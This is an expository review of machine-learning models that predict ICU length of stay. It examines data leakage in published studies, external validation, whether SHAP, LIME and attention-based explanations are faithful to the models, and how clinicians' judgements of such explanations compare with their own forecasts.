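*Enhanced Prediction of Intensive Care Unit Length of Stay* (Tella and Balasundaram, 2025) reports similarly high scores on the full MIMIC-III database. Its random forest has an R² of 0.89 and a mean absolute error of 1.6 days. A stacked model, which combines the predictions of several others, has an R² of 0.86 and classifies 94.7% of stays correctly.

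The paper lists "ICU stay duration" among the features derived from the data. If the models received this feature, their inputs included the value they were meant to predict. But the wording may be imprecise, because the paper's simplest model has an R² of only 0.48, which would be surprisingly low if its inputs included the exact length of each stay.

There is also reason to doubt the results because the paper doesn't specify when during the stay the model makes its prediction. The inputs include information from clinical notes and flags for drugs and procedures at any time during the ICU stay. A patient who stays for a month is more likely to need dialysis at some point than one who leaves after a day, so without a cut-off time, the model can use events from the whole stay to predict its length.

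Tella and Balasundaram didn't explain their models' predictions but suggest doing so in future. A simple feature ranking might have been useful. If "ICU stay duration" had appeared at the top, readers would have recognized it as leaked information rather than a clinical finding.

Leakage can also cause harm when no doctor uses the predictions. Hospitals compare actual with expected lengths of stay to judge how well their ICUs perform. Badawi (2025), in *Machine Learning Helps Develop Better ICU Benchmarking Model*, argues that many current models capture poorly why patients stay longer, and describes a new one for such comparisons. If a benchmarking model used infections that patients caught in the ICU as an input, a unit with poor infection control would get a longer expected stay, as if its patients had been sicker when they arrived.

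### Results with clearer time limits

The more reliable results come from studies that specify when the model makes its prediction and which data it has by then. The 2019 benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues uses 17 routine clinical measurements from MIMIC-III and no diagnosis codes. It scores hourly forecasts of remaining stay with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for predicting a range of days close to the correct one. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The best neural networks scored about 0.45 and logistic regression about 0.40, a modest advantage for the more complex models.

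In 2021, Rocheteau, Liò and Hyland improved on the standard neural networks with a model called temporal pointwise convolution. It uses two sets of filters at once. One tracks each measurement over time, for example to detect falling blood pressure. The other combines different measurements from the same hour, so the model can use low blood pressure and a fast heart rate together. They also trained the model to predict death, which improved its forecasts of length of stay.

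The model's mean absolute error for the remaining stay was 2.28 days in MIMIC-IV and 1.55 days in eICU. Compared with always predicting the median, it cut the error by about half in MIMIC-IV and by more than 40% in eICU. An average error of two days is still large when the typical ICU stay lasts about two days.

On yes-or-no questions with clear time limits, Wang and colleagues' random forest had an AUROC of 0.76, and XGBoost in Garber and Okhrin's Bern study scored 0.78 after 40 minutes and 0.68 after two days. These scores are well below 98% or 100%, but they come from different patients and questions, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of leakage. Still, an AUROC close to 1 for a first-day prediction is a reason to check for a fault before considering the explanation.

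Language models haven't clearly made predictions more accurate. Al Musawi and colleagues tested several ways of turning clinical notes into numbers, including BioClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical text. XGBoost and a neural network had the best F1 score among the complex models, 0.789, for telling short stays from long ones. They used codes, laboratory results, vital signs and symptoms mentioned in the notes, but not the full text. Logistic regression, a simpler model, scored 0.787 with a combination of inputs that included the text.

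The notes could also leak information. The paper says that its predictions use data from the first 24 hours, but it describes joining all the notes from an admission in chronological order before passing them to the language model. If that includes later notes, the model's input could mention complications or even the discharge. BioClinicalBERT was also trained on notes from MIMIC-III, which may have included those of patients in the test set. This probably has a smaller effect, because the language model wasn't trained to predict their length of stay, but testing on records from another hospital would remove the doubt.

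Foundation models trained on health records, such as the transformer that Ramadan and colleagues used for comparison, learn to predict the next entry in a patient's history. This could make leakage easier to avoid, because a model that reads events in order can't use later ones. But the order must reflect when staff entered the information. If developers place the final billing codes at the start of an admission, the model can use leaked information just as a simple regression can.

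### What testing at another hospital can catch

Testing the model on patients from another hospital would have exposed the fault in the lung cancer study. Those patients would all be real rather than mixtures of patients from the training data, so a model that had memorised its training set would have scored lower.

Few studies of length of stay include external validation. Al Musawi and colleagues describe one that trained boosted trees on eICU and tested them on MIMIC-III. They report an AUROC of 0.747 for prolonged ICU stays but don't say which database it comes from. A MIMIC-III result would suggest that a model can still rank patients usefully in a different hospital, while an eICU result would show only how the model performed on the kind of data it was trained on.

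eICU includes many hospitals, so researchers can use it to test whether a model works in a new one, but only if they keep whole hospitals out of the training data. If they split the patients at random, most hospitals will have patients in both the training and test sets, and the model can learn the discharge habits of the hospitals where it is tested.

Testing a model at a second hospital may not reveal leakage from billing codes, however. If that hospital's database also contains codes that staff assigned after discharge, the model will have the same leaked information and may score just as well. Ramadan and colleagues found 37 studies that used such codes, and at least four of them mention external validation in their titles. Those four predict outcomes other than length of stay, but the same problem would arise for length of stay.

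A more reliable check is to run the model in a working hospital without showing its predictions to staff. The model would make each forecast using only the data in the computer system at that moment, so codes entered later would be missing. Researchers would later compare the forecasts with the actual stays. Because staff wouldn't see the forecasts, they couldn't affect the result by changing a patient's care in response.

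## Whether attributions describe what the model computed

A model can predict well at every hospital that tests it and still have an explanation that misdescribes how it works. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of models that read text, defines an explanation as plausible if people find it reasonable and faithful if it identifies the inputs the model relied on. A doctor's approval of a feature list headed by "ventilator" shows only that the list is plausible. To test whether it is faithful, researchers have to change the inputs and see how the predictions change.

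### Keeping or deleting the top features

There are two standard tests. Comprehensiveness measures how far a prediction falls when researchers delete the features that the explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when they keep only those features. If m(x) is the probability the model gives to its original answer for patient *x*, and *r* is the set of top-ranked features, then

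comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and a sufficiency score near zero. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) extends both tests to numerical predictions by squaring the change in each patient's prediction and averaging over patients. It applies the tests to neural networks that predict length of stay from MIMIC-III.

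In the invented model with ventilation and age, SHAP ranked ventilation first. For a patient with both factors, the model predicts 10 days. Deleting ventilation lowers the prediction by 6 days, to 4, while keeping only ventilation lowers it by 3, to 7. An explanation that ranked age first would do worse on both tests, because deleting age lowers the prediction by only 3 days and keeping only age lowers it by 6.

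A feature can also pass one test and fail the other. Urea and creatinine are waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose a model adds 4 days if *either* is high, and a patient has high levels of both. Keeping only urea preserves the prediction, so urea passes the sufficiency test. Deleting urea changes nothing, because creatinine is still high, so urea fails the comprehensiveness test. If the model adds 4 days only when *both* are high, urea fails the first test and passes the second. Scores therefore depend on how many features researchers delete. DeYoung and colleagues average scores over several amounts, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and compare each explanation with a random ranking.

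A good score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that developers can sharply raise scores on these tests without changing the model's accuracy. On one text task, the comprehensiveness score of a random explanation rose from 0.05 to 0.65.

### Patients who could not exist

Most models of hospital records need a value for every feature, so researchers usually "delete" a value by replacing it with something uninformative, such as the average. In the graph study's data, the average mean blood pressure is about 79. If a patient in shock has a pressure that peaks at 70 with each heartbeat, replacing their mean pressure with 79 would make the mean higher than the peak, which is impossible.

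One way to test an attribution is to change a feature, such as mean blood pressure, and measure how much the prediction changes. If systolic and diastolic pressure stay the same, the altered record may be unlike any in the training data, and the model's prediction may be little better than a guess. A large change might show that the model relied on mean pressure, or only that the altered record was strange. Switching off the "ventilator" feature causes the same problem if the record still contains ventilator readings. LIME and common versions of SHAP also query the model on altered records, so the problem can affect an explanation as well as the test of it.

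One remedy is to delete the features from the training data too and retrain the model, so that it is tested on the same kind of records it was trained on. But the retrained model may recover the deleted information from other features, as in Hussain and colleagues' study of surgical patients.

### Two ways to share credit between urea and creatinine

Correlated features also complicate SHAP, which has to fill in the values it treats as unknown. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to do this. The interventional version draws them from all patients, ignoring any link with the known values. The observational version draws them only from patients who match the known values.

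Suppose a model predicts a stay of 7 days if urea is high and 3 days otherwise, and never uses creatinine. Half the patients in the data have high levels of both and half have high levels of neither, so the average prediction is 5 days. For a patient with high levels of both, the SHAP values for the two features add up to 2 days, the difference between that patient's prediction and the average.

| What is known about the patient | Interventional prediction (days) | Observational prediction (days) |
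|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| High urea | 7 | 7 |
| High creatinine | 5 | 7 |
| Both | 7 | 7 |
| **Credit to urea** | **2** | **1** |
| **Credit to creatinine** | **0** | **1** |

The versions differ only when creatinine alone is known. In these data, high creatinine implies high urea, so the observational prediction is already 7. Shapley's rule then gives creatinine half the credit, although the model does not use it.

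Chen and colleagues found the same effect in data from an American health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Observational SHAP also assigned credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use, because body mass index was correlated with features the model did use. Interventional SHAP assigned no credit to body mass index.

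They argue that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose. In a test with loan applicants, changing the features that interventional SHAP ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those that observational SHAP ranked highest. In a simulation with gene data from leukaemia patients, observational SHAP found more of the genes that determined the outcome. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes observational values as potentially misleading when features are highly correlated.

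The interventional version seems more faithful, since it gives no credit to a feature that the model ignores. But its attributions also depend on the model's predictions for combinations of features that no real patient has. A second model might start at 3 days, add 10 for high urea and subtract 6 for high creatinine. Every real patient has both or neither, so it would predict 7 or 3 days, the same as the original. Interventional SHAP would give urea +5 days and creatinine −3. Those values describe the formula correctly, but a clinician could easily conclude from them that one sign of kidney failure shortens a stay. Observational SHAP would give each feature 1 day in both models.

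According to Chen and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values observationally but approximated them with the interventional calculation. If a length-of-stay paper reports only "SHAP values", readers therefore can't tell whether they are observational or interventional. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that researchers state such assumptions alongside their results.

Redundant features can also weaken an explanation without affecting accuracy. Cornelis and colleagues describe a model that detects pneumonia perfectly from X-ray findings. Adding the white blood cell count can't improve its predictions, but the model may then rely partly on each, so deleting the top feature has less effect.

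### When explanation methods disagree

LIME, SHAP and other methods often rank features differently for the same prediction by the same model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on non-medical data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that used seven features of each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings.

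The methods generally disagreed more when there were more features. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. Explanations of intensive-care models with hundreds of inputs may therefore also disagree, but the pattern had exceptions. When the features were large regions of a photograph, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90.

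The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often ran into such disagreements. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Some methods measure how the prediction responds to a tiny change in a feature, while SHAP compares the patient with an average. Suppose a model adds 4 days once urea passes a threshold, and a patient is far above it. A tiny change in urea has no effect, so the first kind of method assigns urea zero, while SHAP assigns it a large share of the prediction. The two numbers measure different things, so neither is simply "the importance of urea".

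Attributions also depend on the baseline, the patient used for comparison. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that a relevant feature can become irrelevant with a different baseline. Ventilation might add several days to the predicted stay compared with the average ICU patient, but nothing compared with other ventilated patients.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give more similar results. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness because methods that share a flaw can produce the same wrong explanation.

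### A comparison on MIMIC-IV

In *MIMIC-IF*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021) compared explanation methods on intensive-care records, though their models predicted death in hospital, not length of stay. They trained five neural networks on the first 24 hours of 43,005 stays. For each method, they replaced the 10% of each patient's values ranked most important with averages, retrained the network and measured its performance, then repeated this for 20%, 30% and so on. If performance falls quickly, the method has found values that matter for the prediction.

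The table shows results for the most accurate network. Each score summarises how well the retrained networks still identified patients who died, so lower is better.

| Explanation method | Score after removals |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.669 |
| Shapley values from sampled feature orders | 0.668 |
| The network's own attention weights | 0.533 |
| Shapley values approximated from gradients | 0.470 |
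| Integrated Gradients | 0.465 |
| Deleting one feature at a time | 0.408 |
| ArchDetect | 0.382 |

ArchDetect did best on all five networks. It starts with every input set to zero and inserts one of the patient's values. It then divides the change in the prediction by that value and squares the result. Squaring removes the sign, so ArchDetect can rank features but can't show a clinician whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. In this single-feature form, it also doesn't account for interactions between features.

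The poor result for sampled Shapley values doesn't carry over to the tree models in many length-of-stay papers, because TreeSHAP doesn't need such sampling. Each patient had 3,936 values (164 features for each of 24 hours), so estimates from a limited number of random orders may have been very noisy. The gradient version scored better, which also suggests that the approximation matters as much as the theory behind it.

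Meng and colleagues retrained the networks, so they measured how much useful information each method removed, which isn't quite the same as what the original network used. The networks' inputs also included 33 flags for other illnesses, taken from ICD codes. If those codes leaked later diagnoses, a faithful explanation would correctly rank them highly.

They also found that ArchDetect picked similar features in all five networks, and treated this similarity as necessary for correctness, reasoning that the true set of important features is unique. There may be only one true set of causes of death, but different networks can rely on different features, and faithful explanations of those networks should then differ too.

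### One patient, three models

The case of a 46-year-old man in *An Explainable AI Approach using Graph Learning* shows how much explanations can vary between models with the same AUROC. The paper explains the neural network using an extension of Shapley values that also scores interactions.

| Model | Chance of leaving within 7 days | Role of the respiratory diagnosis | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
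| Boosting machine | 34.2% | Lowers the odds by 27.3% | None in the top 15 terms |
| Neural network | 4.6% | Lowers the probability by about 12 points | Largest effect 0.007 points |
| Graph model | 8.5% | Receives 71.8% of attention | Age and respiratory diagnosis, 18.0% of attention |

The boosting machine's 27.3% cut in the odds amounts to about 7.5 points of probability. This is less than the neural network's 12%, so the diagnosis changed the predicted probability more in the neural network, even though 27.3% is the larger figure. The graph model's 71.8% can't be converted to a change in probability because it is a share of attention, not an effect on the prediction.

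Each explanation describes a different model, so these differences don't show that any of them is unfaithful. The respiratory diagnosis was important in all three models for this man, and it also ranked first across all patients. The interactions overlapped far less. The top ten for the boosting machine and the graph model had one pair in common, heart rate with a group of nutritional and anti-inflammatory drugs, and the neural network's top ten had none in common with either. A clinician who sees that age interacts with respiratory disease in the graph model has therefore learned something that may not be true of another model that ranks patients equally well.

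The 18% may partly reflect the choice to run four attention calculations in parallel. Age and the group of nutritional and anti-inflammatory drugs each account for 17.954% of total attention, almost exactly a quarter of the respiratory diagnosis's share. If the network averages the four calculations, as such networks commonly do, one may have put all its weight on age and another all its weight on the drugs. With eight calculations, the same pattern would give age and the drugs about 9% each.

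### Whether attention weights are correct by design

The researchers say the correctness of their explanations is "inherently assured" because the attention weights come from the model itself. The respiratory diagnosis did receive 71.8% of the weight, but it doesn't necessarily account for 71.8% of the prediction, because the model multiplies each weight by the contents of a node. Suppose one node has a weight of 0.9 and holds the number 1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and holds 20. The first contributes 0.9 to the sum and the second contributes 2. The graph model's calculation is more complicated than this, so its weights alone can't show which node mattered most.

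Researchers who work on language models have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. They also argued that a fair test has to consider the whole model, because it learns its attention weights together with its other parts.

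DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention weights are not faithful explanations in general, probably because networks mix their inputs before weighting them. The graph model does this too, so weight on the "respiratory" node is partly weight on age, drugs and all the other inputs. The model's interaction scores are intended to account for this mixing, but they are also computed from attention weights.

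The *ERASER* results on text tasks show that agreement with human judgement can overstate how well attention describes what a model computed. On film reviews, attention agreed more closely than LIME with the passages that people had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280), but deleting the words that LIME ranked highest changed the predictions more (comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129). On a fact-checking task, attention scored 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for a random ranking, while LIME scored 0.212. In the MIMIC-IV comparison, attention did better than random but worse than several other methods, so it carries some information about importance but is not a reliable measure of it.

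A different design can guarantee that part of an explanation is faithful. One model selects a few passages, and a separate model makes the prediction from those passages alone, so anything left out can't have affected the second model. The graph model has no such guarantee, because information from every node can reach the final prediction.

### What the graph model's tests measured

The graph study also includes a perturbation test on patients with both a respiratory diagnosis and a diagnosis involving the blood-forming organs, the most and least important diagnoses according to the attention weights. The researchers deleted one diagnosis at a time. Deleting the blood diagnosis hardly changed the weights on other features, but deleting the respiratory diagnosis changed them drastically, and age became the most important feature.

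This shows that the attention weights respond to the inputs, and more to one diagnosis than the other. But the researchers report only how attention changed, not how predictions changed, and the weights could shift in this way even if the final network made little use of them. If they had also recorded each patient's predicted chance of discharge before and after the deletion, the experiment would have tested comprehensiveness.

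The researchers also tested whether interaction scores help separate patients who left within seven days from those who stayed longer. They used t-SNE to place patients with similar attention scores close together on a two-dimensional map. They then calculated a separation index, which runs from 0 when the two groups are fully mixed to 1 when they are fully apart. The index was 0.097 with scores for 30 features and rose to 0.171 when scores for 30 interactions were added.

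Those figures come from a single pair of maps. Over ten runs with the same settings, the average gain was 0.052, smaller than the 0.074 in the published pair but statistically significant. The groups overlap heavily even at 0.171, but the gain is reasonable evidence that the interaction scores contain information related to length of stay. A separate regression also supports this, since adding the top ten interactions to the top ten features raised a measure of fit from 0.218 to 0.228.

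Neither result shows that the scores describe how the model reached its predictions. The separation index compares explanations with what happened to patients, not with what the model predicted. If the model wrongly predicts a short stay, a faithful explanation should resemble those of other patients with short predicted stays, which would worsen the index. The boosting machine's terms add up exactly to its output on the log-odds scale. Adding its interaction terms didn't improve the index, which changed by −0.001 on average at the same settings. The index rates attention weights above these exact terms, so it can't be measuring faithfulness.

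## Whether attributions match clinical reasoning

Papers on length of stay more often check whether an explanation is plausible than whether it is faithful. Some researchers judge the plausibility of their own feature rankings, others search the medical literature for supporting findings, and a few ask clinicians who had no part in building the model. The researchers' own judgement is the weakest of these checks, because researchers who want their model to succeed are unlikely to find its results implausible.

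### A plausible ranking from a model that barely predicts

*Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, by Victoria Nguyen and Rahul Mittal, shows how easily a weak model can pass a check of whether its attributions match clinical reasoning. They trained their models on 20,058 ICU patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from MIMIC-IV. The length-of-stay model used boosted trees with 54 features from the first 24 hours.

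According to SHAP, the patient's highest temperature had the largest effect on the predicted stay. Early use of norepinephrine (a drug that raises dangerously low blood pressure), older age, low urine output and low oxygen saturation also lengthened it. Nguyen and Mittal found these results coherent and intuitive, and even concluded from them that deaths reflect sudden collapse while long stays reflect slow organ recovery.

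Nguyen and Mittal then tested the model on 11,475 patients from MIMIC-III. It had an R² of 0.038 and a mean absolute error of 88.9 hours, or 3.7 days. Its root mean squared error was 163.9 hours, compared with about 167 for predicting the average stay for everyone. The model did hardly better than a linear regression, which had an R² of 0.036, and a random forest and a neural network both had R² values below zero. They conclude that first-day data don't contain enough information to predict the stay accurately.

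A model can have a sensible explanation and a very low R². Suppose half of all patients have a fever on the first day. They stay 6 days on average and the others stay 4, with a standard deviation of 5 days within each group. A model that predicts 6 days for patients with a fever and 4 for the rest captures this difference exactly. SHAP attributes +1 day to the fever, which doctors would probably accept. But the variance between the groups is 1 and the variance within them is 25, so R² is 1/26, or about 0.038.

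SHAP divides the prediction among the input features, so its values don't measure how far the prediction is from the actual stay. Any ranking of those features also has one at the top, even if that feature matters little.

The choice of inputs also made a plausible list of top features likely. Nguyen and Mittal limited vital signs and laboratory results to extremes that clinicians find easy to interpret, such as the lowest oxygen saturation of the day. A doctor could explain even a list drawn at random from their features, which might be topped by fast heart rate, low albumin and dialysis. The direction of each effect is a stricter check, because the model could have linked low oxygen to short stays but did not.

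The SHAP values were also calculated on the MIMIC-IV patients used to develop the model, not on the MIMIC-III patients, where its weakness appeared. Some of the patterns in the explanation may therefore not hold in the older data.

Even the MIMIC-III test probably included some patients from the training data, because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap from 2008 to 2012. Nguyen and Mittal kept each patient's records together when they split MIMIC-IV, but they don't describe removing patients who are also in MIMIC-III. Such overlap usually makes a test easier, so it is unlikely to explain the low score.

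### Matching interactions to published studies

The graph model in *An Explainable AI Approach using Graph Learning* scores the attention between each pair of features. Guo and colleagues cited clinical research for each of the ten highest-scoring interactions and concluded that the explanations are consistent with evidence-based medicine.

| Interaction in the graph model | Finding cited in support |
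|---|---|
| Age and respiratory diagnosis | Older people have reduced lung capacity |
| Anti-inflammatory drugs and heart rate | Short-term use of corticosteroids can slow the heart |
| Body temperature and respiratory diagnosis | Temperature affects the mechanics of breathing, in a study of rats |
| Body temperature and age | Normal body temperature differs by age |
| Age and injuries | Injuries are more severe at older ages, in a study of pedestrians hit by traffic |

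Each finding links the two features to each other, but an interaction in a length-of-stay model should mean that one feature's effect on the stay depends on the other. Steroids may well slow the heart, but that doesn't mean a slow heart rate affects length of stay differently in patients who take them. The match for age and respiratory disease comes closest to describing an interaction, because Guo and colleagues reason that weaker lungs may delay recovery.

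The literature could hardly have contradicted the model, because attention scores don't show the direction of an effect. The scores would have appeared to match the literature just as well if steroids made the heart beat faster.

It is also unclear how many other pairs would have passed the search for evidence. The model's 47 features form 1,081 pairs, and medical research has linked the features in many of them. The boosting machine's second-ranked interaction, between age and elective admission, sounds at least as relevant to length of stay, but the researchers searched for evidence only for the pairs on the graph model's list. A better test would mix the top ten pairs with ten random ones and have someone who doesn't know which is which look for studies in which the two features jointly affect length of stay.

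### What six physicians thought

As part of the graph study, six practising ICU physicians in central Texas rated their agreement with five statements about how age and various diagnoses affect length of stay, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The two statements about patients in general had mean scores below 3, so on average the physicians leaned towards disagreeing with them. The other three concerned the 46-year-old man whose respiratory diagnosis received most of the model's attention. The statement about his age and respiratory diagnosis had a mean of 3.33, and the statements that added skin problems and mental disorders scored about the same.

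A mean of 3.33 from six physicians is very mild support, since 3 means "neither agree nor disagree". Two physicians who agreed and four who were neutral would produce this mean. With so few respondents, a single changed answer would move it noticeably.

The researchers had expected the physicians to accept the respiratory explanation and to be little affected by the additions, and the similar scores fit that expectation. But the scores would also be similar if the physicians were mostly judging whether such a patient would stay long and paying little attention to the reasons. Including a statement with a deliberately wrong reason would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

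Guo and colleagues report the disagreement in their results, but their conclusions are more favourable. They write that the survey shows "general agreement among ICU clinicians with the patient-level explanations", and later that it demonstrates that the model "provides accurate explanations". But physicians' agreement can't show that an explanation is accurate, and the agreement here was slight. Texas McCombs' *AI Can Open Up Beds in the ICU*, the university's article about the research, omits the ratings. It reports that four of the six physicians thought the model could improve staffing and resource management. Those comments are about the value of a forecast, and the physicians might have said the same about a forecast with no explanation.

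The sample is small, but the two sets of statements may differ because physicians can easily think of a reason why one particular man with lung disease stayed long, while a claim about patients in general has to fit everyone they remember. If so, agreement about single patients is the easier test to pass, and single-patient explanations are also what a hospital would show at the bedside.

### How well physicians predict length of stay

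The physicians' disagreement with the attributions is evidence against the model only if physicians know what makes stays long, and their own forecasts suggest that their knowledge is limited.

In *ICU Physicians Are Unable to Accurately Predict Length of Stay at Admission*, Nassar and Caruso (2015) asked admitting physicians at a cancer hospital to predict whether each patient would stay under 2 days, 2 to 5 days, or more than 5 days. The physicians were right for 52.7% of 2,955 admissions. When they predicted more than 5 days, they were right only 31.1% of the time. Accuracy was not related to the physicians' characteristics. Nassar and Caruso conclude that physicians should ideally not make such predictions at admission.

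*Predicting intensive care unit length of stay* (Santos, Resende and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 65 physicians and 555 patients in three São Paulo hospitals. The physicians chose the right band for 61% of patients, but always answering "2 to 5 days" would have been right for 49%. The study also compared the physicians with commercial software that forecasts length of stay from first-day data.

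| Numbers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Physicians' predictions and actual stays | 0.34 |
| Software's predictions and actual stays | 0.36 |
| Physicians' predictions and software's predictions | 0.46 |

The physicians' and the software's predictions agreed with each other more than either agreed with the actual outcomes. Both presumably used many of the same signs of illness from the first day, and neither could predict a later infection or a delay in finding a ward bed. An explanation from this software might have seemed sensible to the physicians because the software missed the same things they did.

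Santos and colleagues also found that the best estimate of the stay from a physician's prediction was 2.85 days plus 0.49 times that prediction, so a prediction of ten days gave an estimate of 7.75. Even with this correction, the physicians' predictions accounted for only 12% of the variation in length of stay and were off by 4.11 days on average. With the same kind of correction, the software's predictions accounted for 13% and were off by 4.17 days.

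Physicians may do better when they predict the whole hospital stay. In *Physicians' Ability to Predict Hospital Length of Stay*, emergency physicians predicted the stays of patients they were admitting, and their predictions generally differed from the actual stay by 1.76 days. But the range of expected errors was about 15 days wide for patients aged 65 and over, and errors grew with length of stay.

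All this weakens the Texas survey as evidence for or against trusting the explanations. A model that outperforms physicians will sometimes have to use patterns they don't recognise, so they may reject explanations that are correct. If they accept every explanation, the model may only be reproducing what they already believe.

Clinicians' judgement is more useful for rejecting absurd explanations than for confirming sensible ones. A doctor who can't tell whether a patient will stay four days or nine can still see that an identification number, or a diagnosis nobody has made yet, is a bad reason for a prediction.

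### When the record contains clinicians' decisions

Attributions and clinical reasoning can also differ because hospital records describe what staff did as well as how ill the patient was. A worried nurse takes readings more often. A doctor who suspects shock orders a lactate test, and the order is a sign of concern before any result comes back. A model can learn from these decisions even though they don't cause long stays.

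In the graph study, for example, one input counts how many vital signs staff recorded in each two-hour period. The boosting machine's third most important interaction combined the patient's oxygen level in hours 12 to 14 with the number of recordings in hours 34 to 36. Clinicians would not say that the number of recordings kept a patient in intensive care, but it may be a good sign of how worried the staff were, and an explanation that mentioned it would be faithful to the model.

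Missing readings can have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues entered −1 for any two-hour period without a reading, so their models could distinguish missing readings from real ones. An attribution to "mean blood pressure, hours 46 to 48" might then reflect either the pressure or the lack of a measurement, and the label doesn't show which. They found that other ways of filling the gaps made no significant difference to the results, so this may matter little in their data.

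Attributions to drugs are harder to interpret because they resemble medical reasoning. In the atrial fibrillation study, norepinephrine was among the strongest predictors of a long stay. Its use indicates that a doctor judged the patient's blood pressure to be dangerously low. A clinician's agreement with this explanation is partly circular, because the model learned from the decisions of similar clinicians. Heparin, which prevents blood clots, and metoprolol, which slows the heart, also made small contributions. Nguyen and Mittal caution that these contributions may reflect other illnesses or treatment strategies, not effects of the drugs.

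Signals like these depend on local habits. Suppose doctors at one hospital order six or more blood gas tests on the first day only for patients who worry them, and those patients stay two days longer than others. If the hospital then required six tests for every ventilated patient, a model trained on the old records would predict longer stays for many patients who are no sicker than before. The attribution would correctly identify the tests as the reason for the longer prediction, and a clinician used to treating many tests as a sign of severe illness would probably accept it.

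Other causes of a long stay aren't among the model's inputs. Nguyen and Mittal suggest that bed availability, discharge planning and arrangements for later care account for many of their model's errors on long stays. None of the three ICUs in the São Paulo study had explicit discharge criteria, and the ICU physician and the patient's specialist made the decision together. About a third of the discharged patients went to a semi-intensive care unit, which only one of the hospitals had. Clinicians may expect a long stay for reasons like these, which a SHAP plot of first-day measurements can't show.

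A model may still pick up some of this through other features. The atrial fibrillation model predicted longer stays for patients who came from another hospital, and Nguyen and Mittal suggest that such patients are more complex or more severely ill. That is reasonable, but these patients might also live far away and wait longer for a place near home. The attribution is consistent with both explanations, and a clinician would choose between them from experience.

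Santos and colleagues note that sicker patients tend to stay longer, but the most critically ill are more likely to die, which can shorten the average stay. A model that captures this pattern might give a very alarming laboratory result a negative attribution. Many clinicians would think this was an error, even when the attribution correctly describes both the model and the data.

### Scoring attributions against validated features

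Some researchers have tried to replace judgements of plausibility with a score. In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied a foundation model trained on the records of 2.57 million patients at Stanford. One task was to predict, at the end of the day of admission, whether a patient would stay in hospital for at least seven days. This is close to the usual length-of-stay question but covers the whole hospital stay. The other was to predict transfer to intensive care.

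They listed features that earlier research had validated as predictors. For hospital stay, these were diagnoses, a frailty score built from 109 diagnosis codes, and vital signs from an established warning score. They then used SHAP to find the most influential events in patients' records and calculated

R = influential events on the list / all influential events

This R, which is unrelated to R², was 0.31 (2,257 / 7,296) for hospital stay and 0.27 (1,985 / 7,305) for transfer to intensive care. Huang and colleagues describe this as good alignment with clinical knowledge.

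That seems generous, since about seven in ten influential events were not on the list. The score also needs a baseline. Five vital signs account for 2,109 of the influential events in the hospital-stay task, and staff record vital signs frequently. If 31% of all events in the records were on the list, a random selection would also score 0.31. A model could raise its score by not using helpful information that nobody has validated yet.

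More basically, the attributions don't describe the foundation model. Huang and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to imitate its yes-or-no predictions and applied SHAP to that network. The smaller network's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 18% of the test cases counted as long stays. That is close to the 17% that the foundation model predicted and well below the 24% that occurred, so the researchers seem to have scored the smaller network against the foundation model's predictions. If so, the smaller network identified only 60% of the patients whom the foundation model had flagged for a long stay, and the foundation model had not flagged 59% of the patients whom the smaller network did. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between the two models.

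### Explanations written by language models

Doctors reason by connecting findings into an account of what is wrong with the patient, which a list of attributions doesn't do. Language models can write such accounts, and recent studies have tested them on predictions of death and sepsis, but not on length of stay.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, used XGBoost to predict death in hospital for patients in a small public sample of eICU. They gave a language model each patient's first-day data and predicted risk, and asked it to explain the risk either in response to a single prompt or in four steps: interpreting the data, applying clinical guidelines, weighing possible causes and writing the explanation. For 14 patients, they compared the explanations with the three features that SHAP ranked highest.

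| Automated score | Single prompt | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of clinical guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |
| Overlap with SHAP's top three features | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Direction matches the predicted risk | 92.9% | 78.6% |

The overlap score is the number of features named in both explanations divided by the number named in at least one. If the narrative and SHAP each name three features and share one, the score is 1/5, or 0.2. Both versions averaged below 0.2. The four-step version used guidelines far more than the other version and overlapped less with SHAP.

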